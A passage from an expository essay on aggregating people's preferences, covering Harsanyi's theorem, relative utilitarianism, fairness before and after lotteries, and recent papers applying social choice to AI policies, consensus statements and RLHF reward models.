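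But two observers might make different judgements. Harsanyi replied that people's preferences have causes, and that we would all share one fundamental preference if we could set aside our personal characteristics. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this shared preference to the Holy Grail and take no position on whether believing in it would stop observers from disagreeing. Mongin and Pivato object that giving up all of one's own preferences is like giving up one's identity, which leaves it unclear who is making the judgement.

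If observers do disagree, someone has to combine their rankings of possible lives. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining them leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They consider three ways out and recommend looking for rules that violate Arrow's fourth condition. So even with empathy, comparing two options may require us to consider others.

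Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, wanted a unit that didn't depend on an observer, so he proposed the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice and counted it equally for everyone. An experiment could in principle measure such units, but it's hard to see why they should count equally. If Ada notices ten steps in sweetness between two cakes and Ben notices only two, Edgeworth's method would count getting the better cake instead of the other as five times as valuable for Ada, even if Ben enjoys the difference just as much.

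### Reading the comparison off the weights

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't determine how large each person's weight is. In an earlier example, a society gave Ada a weight of 0.6 and Ben 0.4. Broome thinks such ethical judgements are part of what gives amounts of well-being their meaning. On his view, if we judge it better to give Ada her best outcome than to give Ben his, we have also judged that she benefits more. With these weights, Ada's move from her worst outcome to her best is worth one and a half times as much as Ben's.

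This makes the total of people's well-being equal to the overall good by definition, so we no longer need to measure well-being before we add it up. But it also means we can't justify helping Ada by saying that she would benefit more, because our only basis for saying so is that we have already decided to help her. Most people who compare her severe pain with Ben's wish to play his stereo seem instead to start from how bad the pain is and conclude that she should have the generator.

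To infer people's weights from a society's choices, we also need an argument for numbering each person's utilities in a particular way. The economists Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo interpret the ratio of two people's weights as the rate at which an observer is willing to trade one person's utility for the other's. Karni and Weymark point out that this ratio depends on how we number each person's utilities.

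Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require us to compare one person's well-being with another's. The theorem's weights are constants with units. A shopper can work out the cost of 2 kilograms of apples and 3 litres of milk from a price per kilogram and a price per litre, without comparing kilograms with litres. Similarly, Ada's weight could convert units of her well-being into units of social value, and Ben's could convert units of his.

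This shows that weighted utilitarianism is coherent even if Ada's and Ben's well-being have no common unit. But the shopper gets her prices from the shop, whereas someone has to set the rate at which a group trades Ada's benefits for Ben's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice doesn't require comparisons of welfare between people in a narrow sense, but argues that it does require comparisons between people in a broader sense. The group's rate seems to be a comparison in this broader sense, whether or not we call it a comparison of well-being.

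### Relative utilitarianism

Another way to set the weights is to give every person's utility the same range. *Relative utilitarianism* assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to her best, uses her choices among lotteries to place the other options in between, and ranks options by the sum of everyone's utilities. It therefore needs no information beyond people's preferences.

The shop that Ann and Bob share shows how it works. Relative utilitarianism picks mode b, with a total of 1.095. Now suppose a new mode, e, becomes available, with sales of 120 for Ann and 80 for Bob:

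| Mode | Sales of Ann and Bob | Scores without e | Total without e | Scores with e | Total with e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60, 80 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.333, 0 | 0.333 |
| b | 50, 110 | 0.667, 0.429 | **1.095** | 0.222, 0.429 | 0.651 |
| c | 30, 150 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | **1** |
| e | 120, 80 | – | – | 1, 0 | **1** |

Mode c now beats b by 1 to 0.651, although neither Ann nor Bob feels any differently about b and c. Ann's range of sales has grown from 30 to 90, so each thousand dollars of her sales counts a third as much as before. If the shop then finds it can't run e but forgets to take it off the list, Ann gets her worst mode.

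On a committee, Bob could exploit this by proposing modes that Ann would love but that have no chance of winning, since each one reduces the weight of everything else she wants. Karni and Weymark describe the same kind of reversal and concede that it is arguably an unsatisfactory feature of the rule. They don't claim to have a compelling argument for using relative utilitarianism to make collective decisions.

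Dhillon and Mertens keep as much of Arrow's fourth condition as they can. d'Aspremont and Gevers restate their axioms in terms of utilities. The social ranking must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and the Pareto principle, must not depend on people's names or on anyone's zero or scale, and must satisfy a technical continuity condition. Two further axioms are more distinctive:

- *Independence of redundant alternatives:* an option makes no difference to the ranking of the others if some lottery over those others gives everyone the same utilities as it does.
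- *Consistency:* suppose someone who was indifferent between all options acquires preferences but is still indifferent between x and y. If x was at least as good as y before, it still is.

The first axiom permits the reversal in the shop, because no mixture of a, b and c gives Ann sales of 120. But it prevents some manipulation. Bob can't change the ranking by proposing "a for half the year and c for the other half", or by listing mode c twice under different names.

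Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all of Dhillon and Mertens's axioms. They describe their main change to Arrow's framework as dropping the requirement that the social ranking ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dhillon published a different set of axioms in 1998, but Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to a result she used. Karni and Weymark report that it is not known whether her 1998 theorem is correct.

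### Equal strength, equal weight

Karni and Weymark give a shorter derivation of relative utilitarianism by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's theorem. They measure how strongly Ada prefers one lottery to another by the difference between her 0-to-1 utilities for them. If her utility is 0.7 for tea and 0.5 for coffee, she prefers tea by 0.2. Their *impartiality* axiom requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries when only two people care which is chosen and those two have opposite preferences of equal strength.

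By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's 0-to-1 utilities. Suppose that moving from coffee to tea raises Ada's utility by 0.2, lowers Ben's by 0.2 and leaves everyone else's the same. By impartiality the group is indifferent, so

0.2·w_Ada − 0.2·w_Ben = 0,

and the two weights are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of people.

The argument requires such a conflict between any two people. Karni and Weymark assume that for each person there are two lotteries that only she has a preference between. Mixing Ada's pair with Ben's in equal parts gives a choice that matters only to the two of them. If one of them cares more about it, we can reduce that person's stake until both care equally.

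Karni and Weymark show that equal weights can be derived from a single set of people's preferences, as long as we know how strong those preferences are. Mongin and d'Aspremont had thought this required comparing what society does under different sets of preferences.

Weymark also helped develop the objection that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities needn't measure well-being. He and Karni answer it with a normative assumption that differences in 0-to-1 utilities are the right measure of gains and losses for social purposes. They admit that people's choices don't require this measure, since we could just as well measure Ada's strength of preference by the square root of the difference. Their reasons for preferring their own measure include its simplicity and the fact that two equally strong claims remain equally strong if we dilute both in the same way. They describe these reasons as contentious.

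The assumption treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. That seems fair when Ann and Bob run businesses of different sizes, but much less fair when Ada needs the generator to relieve severe pain and Ben wants it for his stereo. If each person's utility is proportional to their hours of use, every way of dividing the day gives a total of 1, so relative utilitarianism ranks giving Ada the whole day and giving her nothing equally.

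Normalising utilities also doesn't settle how to distribute them. In the shared radio example, everyone's utility already runs from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism is the same as the sum rule and never plays stations a or b. We could instead apply another welfare function to the normalised utilities. Karni and Weymark cite a 2013 paper by the economist Yves Sprumont that gives axioms for doing this with leximin.

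### Ranking a policy by how many others it beats

Someone designing an AI system for a group faces the same problem if she learns each person's reward function from that person's behaviour, because behaviour doesn't reveal the function's scale.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids reward scales by using only each person's ranking of policies. It measures how good a policy is for Ada by the fraction of all possible policies that she ranks below it. This is a continuous version of the Borda count, which gives points by rank.

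Calculating this fraction by listing all the policies is impractical, because a system with 243 possible states and six actions has 6²⁴³ deterministic policies, a number with 190 digits. Alamdari and colleagues instead turn the problem into a geometric one. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states, the available actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. They then describe a policy by the proportion of time it spends taking each action in each state.

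These fractions can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the long run, the system must also enter each state as often as it leaves it. These constraints are all linear, so the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, the *occupancy polytope*. A person's average reward is the sum of the fractions, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The policies that give her the same reward as policy x therefore lie on a flat cut through the polytope, with the policies she considers worse on one side. The volume on that side, divided by the total volume, is the share of policies she considers worse than x. Multiplying her rewards by 10 or adding a constant to them doesn't move the cut.

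The simplest example is the shared radio, which has one state and five actions. Each point of the polytope is a way of dividing the whole day among the stations. The Nash product splits the day equally, so station a gets a fifth of it. Station a gets less than that in 59% of all schedules, so the equal split is better for person 1 than 59% of schedules. For person 3, who likes two stations, it is better than 52%.

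### Vetoes and quantiles

Once we can measure sets of policies by volume, we can carry over fairness conditions from voting. The *proportional veto core* gives any x% of the people the power to veto x% of the policies. For example, 60% of the people can block the chosen policy if they all prefer every policy in some set to it, and that set contains more than 40% of all policies.

One way to find a policy that no group can block is to have each of n people in turn eliminate slightly less than 1/n of the total volume of policies, always removing the ones they like least among those that remain. Some policies are left at the end, and no group of s people can block any of them. Each member likes a remaining policy at least as much as everything they eliminated, so any policies the whole group prefers to it must be outside what its members removed. The members removed almost s/n of the volume,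 and the rest of the volume is too small to contain the set they would need to block the policy. Chaudhury and colleagues used this method to combine machine learning models from different sources, and it also works for policies.

*Quantile fairness* protects individuals. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone ranks it above at least a fraction q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are and however much they disagree.

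That policy is the polytope's centre of gravity. By a theorem of the mathematician Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body in d dimensions leaves at least

(d/(d + 1))^d

of its volume on each side. In a triangle, for example, a cut through the centre parallel to one side leaves a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long, so it has 4/9 of the area. As d grows, the fraction falls towards 1/e but never reaches it. Everyone's ranking produces a cut through the same centre, so the policy there beats at least 1/e of all policies for every person at once. An earlier result about dividing indivisible goods guaranteed only half as much, and relied on an unproved conjecture.

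No larger guarantee is possible, although the example that Alamdari and colleagues give needs to be reversed to show this. In their example, each person likes a different action, and when there are many actions, everyone prefers dividing the time equally to about 63% of policies. If each person instead dislikes a different action, at least one person must put up with the action she dislikes for an equal share of the time or more. With five actions, the person who fares worst under the best policy for the group prefers it to only 41% of policies, and this figure falls towards 37% as the number of actions grows.

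The centre of gravity does not depend on what people want, so it is often a poor choice. The *max-quantile* rule selects the highest q that everyone can have, and breaks ties by the sum of rewards. In the shared radio example, it gives stations a and b 18.5% of the day each and the other three 21% each. For each of the five people, this schedule is better than 56% of schedules. It is close to the equal split given by the Nash product.

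The other voting rules that Alamdari and colleagues study are harder to compute. No fast algorithm can find a policy that is optimal for as many people as possible, or even guarantee a good approximation, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof represents people as points in a network and draws a line between two people whenever some state forces a choice between what they want. Finding the largest group that can all have their optimal policy then means finding the largest set of points with no lines between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

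Finding a policy that beats a fraction α of all policies for as many people as possible is also hard when α is above 7/8. It is easy when α is at most 1/e, because one policy then satisfies everyone. It is still unknown how hard it is to find the policy with the highest Borda score, but a policy that beats a fraction q of all policies for everyone gets at least q times that score.

Using ranks instead of rewards doesn't remove the dependence on irrelevant options. Suppose Ann likes only station X, Bob likes only station Y, and they share a radio that receives just these two. The max-quantile rule gives each station half the day. If a third station starts broadcasting exactly what Y does, the possible schedules form a triangle instead of a line, and most of its area is schedules that favor Bob. The rule now gives X only 29% of the day, because that schedule is better than half of all possible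 schedules for both Ann and Bob. Relative utilitarianism isn't affected by duplicates like this one because they are redundant.

The max-quantile rule also compares people, because it treats beating 56% of policies as the same achievement for Ada as for Ben. This is another version of the equal-capacity assumption. Like the Nash product, the rule gives them half a day each with the generator.

### An experiment with warehouse inspections

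Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each either normal, at risk or having an incident. The system can inspect at most one warehouse at a time, and an inspection returns that warehouse to normal. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and receives a penalty when one of them has an incident and is not inspected. To represent the unknown scales, they multiplied each person's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of people.

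In one version, five people each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people each care about a random selection of warehouses. The results below are averages over ten random cases, with each person's reward rescaled so that her worst policy gives 0 and her best gives 1. The Gini index measures inequality in these rescaled rewards. The Nash score is their geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product.

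| Rule | Gini index, five people | Nash score, five people | Gini index, ten people | Nash score, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian (leximin on rewards) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Most people for whom it beats 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Most people for whom it beats 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
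| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five people, the sum rule almost ignored one of them, and the max-quantile rule treated everyone nearly alike. The differences in Gini index between these two rules and the egalitarian rule were much larger than the standard errors. With ten people, the max-quantile rule again had the lowest inequality. Its Nash score was slightly below the Borda count's, but the gap was not much larger than the standard errors.

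This comparison is unfair to the sum and egalitarian rules. Both used the raw, randomly scaled rewards, but the table shows the results after rescaling. With five people, one person's penalties could count for 20 times as much as another's. The sum rule then favours the person with the larger penalties because her incidents reduce the total more, and the egalitarian rule favours her because she looks worst off.

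Rescaling the rewards first would have removed this handicap, but Alamdari and colleagues didn't test the sum of rescaled rewards. They also didn't test a policy that maximises the Nash score, which would have had the highest Nash score by definition. So the experiment is good evidence against adding rewards whose scales are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that ranking policies by volume works better than putting everyone on a 0-to-1 scale.

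The method is practical for ten people and 243 states. Every rule took less than ten minutes, after the researchers had sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate the volumes. They say that handling more than thousands of people, states or actions would require better algorithms. A language model writing even a short paragraph has far more than thousands of possible states.

Two later papers use numerical utilities instead of volumes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a statement as a Markov decision process and judges policies by each person's expected utility. It derives these utilities from probabilities so that they are never negative. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) also describes policies by how often they visit each state and take each action, but it minimises a social cost calculated from people's individual costs.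 When that cost function is convex and the environment is fully known, finding the best policy is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. A designer who can defend a common scale therefore doesn't need the volume calculations.

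## Is a fair chance enough, or must the outcome be fair?

An AI system's policy may choose its outputs at random, and most of the rules discussed so far evaluate such a policy by what each person gets on average. Welfare economists have argued since the 1960s about whether averages are enough, starting from a much simpler case.

### Diamond's coin toss

Ada and Ben both want a prize that only one of them can have. Getting it is worth 1 to either of them, and going without is worth 0. One plan gives the prize to Ada, and another tosses a fair coin for it. The total utility is 1 either way, so the sum rule ranks the plans equally. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used this kind of case against Harsanyi. He thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

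The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two plans, since Ada prefers the first and Ben the second. Diamond objects to Harsanyi's other premise, that society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. By symmetry, giving the prize to Ben is as good as giving it to Ada. Under those conditions, we can replace "Ben gets it" with "Ada gets it" in any lottery without making the lottery better or worse. Making this replacement in the coin toss gives Ada the prize for certain, which is the first plan, so the two plans must be equally good.

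Giving up expected utility theory isn't quite enough. Mongin and Pivato point out that the same conclusion follows from *statewise dominance*, which requires a plan to be better if its result is better however the coin lands. Under the version for ties, two plans are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. On heads, both plans give the prize to Ada. On tails, one gives it to Ada and the other to Ben, and these results are equally good. Anyone who prefers the toss must therefore reject a condition that most decision theorists find compelling.

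She also has to explain why one toss is enough. Once the coin lands heads, the choice is again between giving the prize to Ada and tossing a coin. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance, but then the best choice now depends on what could have happened earlier.

Harsanyi replied that a planner should be as rational as anyone else, and that rationality requires following expected utility theory. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute. Harsanyi also argued that neither plan is fairer, because a "great lottery of life" had already decided who would be Ada and who would be Ben. Under either plan, someone who didn't yet know which of the two she would be has an even chance of the prize. But Ben does know who he is, and an imaginary chance of having been Ada is little comfort to him. Grant and his co-authors accommodate this complaint by not requiring the observer to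 treat lotteries over identities and lotteries over outcomes alike.

Broome's reply, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), keeps expected utility theory and describes the outcomes more fully. If Ben has as good a claim to the prize as Ada but gets no chance at it, he is treated unfairly, which is bad for him. Losing a fair toss and being passed over are then different outcomes. If being passed over lowers Ben's utility by 0.2, the total is 0.8 when Ada receives the prize without a toss and 1 under the coin toss. The sum rule therefore favours the toss without violating any of Harsanyi's premises.

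This seems the best reply for someone who wants to keep the sum rule, but somebody has to measure the unfairness, and a defender who may add harms freely can rescue any rule from any counterexample. The reply also causes a problem for Harsanyi's theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that his proof assumes we can combine any outcome for Ada with any outcome for Ben. They consider this harmless because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. But if an outcome includes how it came about, "Ada gets the prize without a toss" and "Ben loses a fair toss for it" can't both be true.

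### Equality before or after the draw

Diamond's example only sets a preference against a tie. The conflict is sharper when a rule gives priority to the worse-off through a concave function such as the square root. The planner can average each person's utility over the coin toss first and then take square roots, or take square roots first and then average. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which the order changes the answer:

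| | Heads: Ada, Ben | Tails: Ada, Ben | Average for each person | Average first, then add the roots | Add the roots, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 | **13.42** | 12 |
| Plan 2 | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 | 13.34 | **13** |

Averaging first favours plan 1, because both people expect slightly more from it. But whichever way the coin lands, the planner's own function gives plan 1 a score of 12 and plan 2 a score of 13. So she chooses plan 1 knowing that she will prefer plan 2 after the toss. This violates statewise dominance, and therefore expected utility theory.

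Averaging last avoids the regret and favours plan 2. But Ada and Ben both prefer plan 1, so choosing plan 2 violates the Pareto principle for lotteries. By Harsanyi's theorem, any rule other than a weighted sum violates the Pareto principle or the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.

Unanimity about lotteries is sometimes spurious. Suppose a project gives Ada 20 and Ben −10 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. If Ada thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and Ben thinks it is 0.4, each expects a gain of 8. They both favor the project only because they disagree about the chance of rain, so a planner could reasonably ignore their agreement. In the table, everyone knows that the coin is fair, so the planner can't dismiss their agreement for that reason. The planner has to say that raising the worst result from 9 to 25 matters more than the half unit that each person expects to lose. Many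 people would accept this, but Ada and Ben can object that the risk is theirs to take.

The choice affects how much a government spends on disasters. A pandemic or a terrorist attack may pose the same small risk to everyone beforehand, then harm a few people very badly. Averaging first shows no inequality in such cases, because everyone's prospects are equal. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico favour averaging last, and want policymakers to consider how equal the outcomes are likely to be rather than how equal people's prospects are.

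Others have looked for a compromise. Marc Fleurbaey takes the equally distributed equivalent of each possible result and then averages these figures. He proved that only rules of this form satisfy statewise dominance and also respect unanimity in two special cases, when there is no risk and when everyone shares the same fate. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler use several sets of weights on people and states, and score a plan by the lowest weighted average it gets. In Mongin and Pivato's illustration there are four sets. Each gives one person 0.7 of the weight and the other 0.3, divided a little unevenly between heads and tails. The table applies both methods to plans for a prize worth 1, using the square root for Fleurbaey's:

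| Plan | Heads: Ada, Ben | Tails: Ada, Ben | Average first, then add the roots | Fleurbaey | Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ada | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Toss a coin for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin for both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half each | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column matches what many people would say about these four plans, but the method has both of the earlier faults. First, it ranks the toss above giving Ada the prize, although the results are equally good however the coin lands. Second, with the same weights, it scores plan 1 in the first table at 37.8 and plan 2 at 40.6, which overrides Ada and Ben's preference for plan 1. Fleurbaey's method has only the second fault, but it gives Ben's chance no value.

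### Policies that draw lots

An AI policy that randomises raises the same problem. Suppose Ada wants an assistant's answers on a disputed question to defend one side, and Ben wants them to defend the other. If half the answers defend each side, both get half of what they want on average and neither can block the policy, but every answer is still one-sided.

The difference between a fair chance and a fair outcome matters less when the same people experience many draws. If Ada and Ben both read the same 100 answers, the chance that either of them finds fewer than 40 to their liking is under 4%. Similarly, everyone who shares the radio hears the whole day's schedule. But if a group publishes one statement and acts on it, there are no further draws to balance the result.

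A compromise can also look worse than the lottery when we judge only by average utilities. Suppose the lottery picks between answers worth 4 to Ada or Ben and nothing to the other, and each averages 2. If we replace these with answers worth 3 to Ada and 1 to Ben, the averages become unequal, but the gap within each answer falls from 4 to 2.

### Consensus statements built token by token

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson use one method for lotteries over statements and another for choosing a single statement. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The statements it could write form a tree. The root is the empty statement, each branch adds a token, and each path ends in a complete statement. To keep the tree finite, Blair and Larson limit the length of statements and consider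 only a few likely tokens at each point.

A person's utility for a statement is estimated as the probability that a language model assigns to the statement when given that person's written opinion. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the statement, given the tokens before it.

Suppose a town is deciding what to do with a street, and the tree contains three statements: "Ban cars", "Allow cars" and "Allow buses". Ada's model starts with "Allow" with probability 0.4 and continues with "buses" with probability 0.75, so her utility for "Allow buses" is 0.3. The other figures below come about in the same way:

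| Statement | Ada | Ben | Probability in the lottery that maximises the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 0.6 | 0.1 | ½ |
| Allow cars | 0.1 | 0.6 | ½ |
| Allow buses | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The lottery gives each person an expected utility of 0.35, so the product is 0.1225. Choosing "Allow buses" for certain gives a product of 0.09. To produce the lottery one token at a time, the system starts with "Ban" or "Allow" with equal probability, and always continues "Allow" with "cars". In general, it chooses each token with the probability that the lottery assigns to it, given the text so far.

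This lottery is in the core because it maximises the Nash product. But the core's guarantee holds only before the draw. Here the draw always selects one side's favourite statement, never the compromise.

Blair and Larson checked the guarantee on small artificial trees with three tokens to choose from at each of four steps. No group could block the Nash lottery, however polarised the simulated people were. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the program works. As polarisation grew, the statement with the largest total utility became very easy to block, and a random choice among all statements also became easier to block.

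The bigger question is whether a statement's probability measures how much a person would like it. Small differences in token probability multiply over the length of a statement. Suppose Ada's model gives each token a probability of 0.5 in one 50-token statement and 0.4 in another. Her utility for the first is then about 70,000 times her utility for the second. With ratios like that, each person in effect values only her favourite statement. If these favourites differ, the lottery comes close to choosing a person at random and publishing her favourite.

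Blair and Larson compared average token probabilities, which avoid this multiplication, with the ratings 42 people gave to five statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model was given more of each person's written opinion, but even with the full text they describe it as "still somewhat low".

Full trees are also far too large to search. Two choices at each of 50 steps give more than a quadrillion statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at a time to shrink the tree. The lottery is then in the core only relative to the statements that remain. Blair and Larson prove that the loss in the Nash product has no upper limit, because the smaller tree may leave out the one statement that everybody likes.

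When the group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson drop the lottery and try to maximise the lowest utility, measured by the logarithm of the statement's probability. They use two search methods, neither of which is guaranteed to find the best statement. *Beam search* keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step. *Lookahead* examines every continuation a few tokens ahead, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats.

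They compared these methods with picking the best of several finished statements, and with the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts candidate statements and then holds a vote on them. Their measure is the perplexity of a statement for the person whose model finds it least likely. A perplexity of 2.87, for example, corresponds to a typical token probability of 1/2.87, or about 0.35. The first experiment used three questions with four or five opinions each, and the model Llama 3.1 8B. In the second, Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions, and both models scored them. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods from each person's point of view. Lower numbers are better throughout:

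| Method | First experiment | Second, scored by Gemma | Second, scored by Llama | Second, worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 (first) or 5 (second) | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 | – | – | – |

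Beam search did well when the same model guided the search and scored the results. When Llama scored statements that Gemma had written, beam search scored lower than even the best of five. This suggests that the search partly exploits quirks of one model's probabilities. The original Habermas statements also came from a different model, which may explain some of their poor score.

One of the statements shows what the measure can miss. Of five people asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two said yes, two said no, and one took a middle position. Beam search scored best on this question with a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which doesn't seem to serve the two who said yes. No participants rated the new statements, so the experiment shows that search can raise the lowest model score, but not that it finds statements people would accept.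 Blair and Larson recommend treating the results as material for discussion, not as decisions.

### A share in the decision

Everything so far measures what people get, on average or in the end. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that people also deserve an equal say in the decision. They cite research by the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who describe a woman who left traffic court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her ticket.

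In a *bandit* problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. Here, each choice gives every person her own reward. Caiata and colleagues define a person's *decision share* as the total probability that the system's policy assigns to her favourite option or options. A policy is procedurally fair if we can divide its probability into n equal parts, one for each person, and assign each person's part entirely to her favourites. If one child always gets the second-best seat in a car while another alternates between the best and the worst, they may do equally well on average, but only the second child ever gets her favourite seat.

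They also define a *procedural core*, which works like the ordinary core but uses decision shares in place of utilities. Maximising the product of decision shares always gives a policy in this core, by the same argument as for utilities. Maximising the product of utilities may not:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's utility | 1 | 0.99 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 |

If option 2 has probability p, the product of expected utilities is (1 − 0.01p)·p, which is largest at p = 1, so the system always chooses option 2. This gives Ada an expected utility of 0.99. She can't block the policy in the ordinary core, because with half of the probability she could get at most 0.5. But she can block it in the procedural core, because her decision share is 0 and using her half of the probability would raise it to ½.

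The procedurally fair policy chooses each option half the time. Compared with always choosing option 2, this raises Ada's utility from 0.99 to 0.995 and lowers Ben's from 1 to 0.5. Unless representation matters a great deal, the example is a better argument against the procedural core than for it. The policy is also very sensitive to small changes in utility. If Ada's utility for option 2 rose by 0.01, both options would be her favourites, and maximising the product of decision shares would mean choosing option 2 every time.

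The learning algorithm has to identify everyone's favourites from noisy rewards. It treats an option as a possible favourite until the evidence rules it out, and it sometimes explores at random, but less often over time. Caiata and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds in which the algorithm is wrong about somebody's favourites grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. But their limit on mistakes is weakest when a person's best two options are nearly equal, as Ada's are.

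They also compared policies on 7,776 simulated problems with known rewards, and on a sample of 50 real voters who had ranked four candidates. The procedural score is the share of probability that we can assign to people's favourites without giving anyone more than 1/n. The other scores measure how close a policy comes to the most equal utilities and to the largest total:

| What the policy maximises | Simulated: procedural, equality, total | 50 voters: procedural, equality, total |
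|---|---|---|
| Product of decision shares | 1.00, 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.90 |
| Product of utilities | 0.82, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Sum of utilities | 0.78, 0.97, 1.00 | 0.38, 0.86, 1.00 |
| Lowest utility | 0.84, 0.99, 0.96 | 0.74, 1.00, 0.80 |

Equal decision shares reduce total utility only slightly in the simulations and by about a tenth with the voters. The result for the voters depends on the utilities the researchers assigned to each voter's first to fourth choices, which were 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1. The equality scores are less informative than they seem because they square differences between numbers from 0 to 1, which makes small gaps even smaller. With two people, a gap of 0.1 lowers the score by at most 0.01.

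Decision shares don't fully capture what the woman in traffic court wanted, either. She wanted the judge to hear her argument, and a one-in-n chance of getting her way would not have given her that. And because only favourites count, a compromise that is everyone's close second gets no probability. Suppose Ada values three options at 1, 0 and 0.9, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. The procedurally fair policy tosses a coin between the first two, which gives each person 0.5 on average but leaves one of them with nothing each time. Both would rather give up their decision shares and take the third option. Caiata and colleagues accept losses of this kind for the sake of representation.

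## What can comparison data reveal, and what can people misreport?

Most of the rules described so far start from people's utilities, or at least from each person's full ranking of the options. But developers who use RLHF usually have only a pool of pairwise comparisons, and some people may have contributed only one.

### From answers to utilities

Most reward models assume that people compare outputs according to the *Bradley-Terry model*. If a person's utilities for outputs x and y are u(x) and u(y), the model sets the chance that she picks x at

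σ(u(x) − u(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

Ada picks x half the time if the utilities are equal, 82% of the time if x leads by 1.5, and 95% of the time if it leads by 3. If we could ask her about the same pair hundreds of times, the consistency of her answers would show how large the difference in utility is for her. This can supply the scale that her choices among lotteries left undetermined, but only if everyone is equally prone to error. If Ada answers carefully and Ben carelessly, her utilities will look larger than his even if they feel equally strongly, and she will count for more in a sum.

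Now suppose that 60% of people prefer output A by 1.5 units, and the other 40% prefer B by 3 units. In the pooled answers, A wins

0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 51%

of the comparisons. Among 100 people, A's supporters would gain 90 units in total from getting A rather than B, and B's supporters would gain 120 from getting B, so the sum rule picks B. A single reward function fitted to the pool scores A slightly higher, and a model trained to maximise that reward will produce A.

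So pooling the answers had the same effect as choosing a welfare function. Each person moves the win rate away from 50%, by 32 percentage points if her preference is 1.5 units strong and by 45 if it is 3. Caring twice as much therefore gives someone only 1.4 times the influence. This falls between adding utilities and counting votes, and the amount of noise in the answers determines where. If all the utility differences were half as large, A would win only 48% of comparisons, and B would come out ahead. If they were ten times as large, A would win 60%. So multiplying everyone's utility by the same number can change the ranking, which cannot happen under any rule in the power family.

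### Pooled training as a Borda count

With more than two outputs, the result also depends on which other outputs people compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here is an output's average win rate against all the others. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each output any score.

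The reason is that the best-fitting rewards r match each output's predicted wins to its actual wins. For every output x,

sum over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over y of the share of people's answers that favour x over y.

If x has a higher reward than x′, it has a better predicted chance against every y, so the left-hand side is larger for x than for x′. The right-hand side must then be larger too, so x has the higher Borda count.

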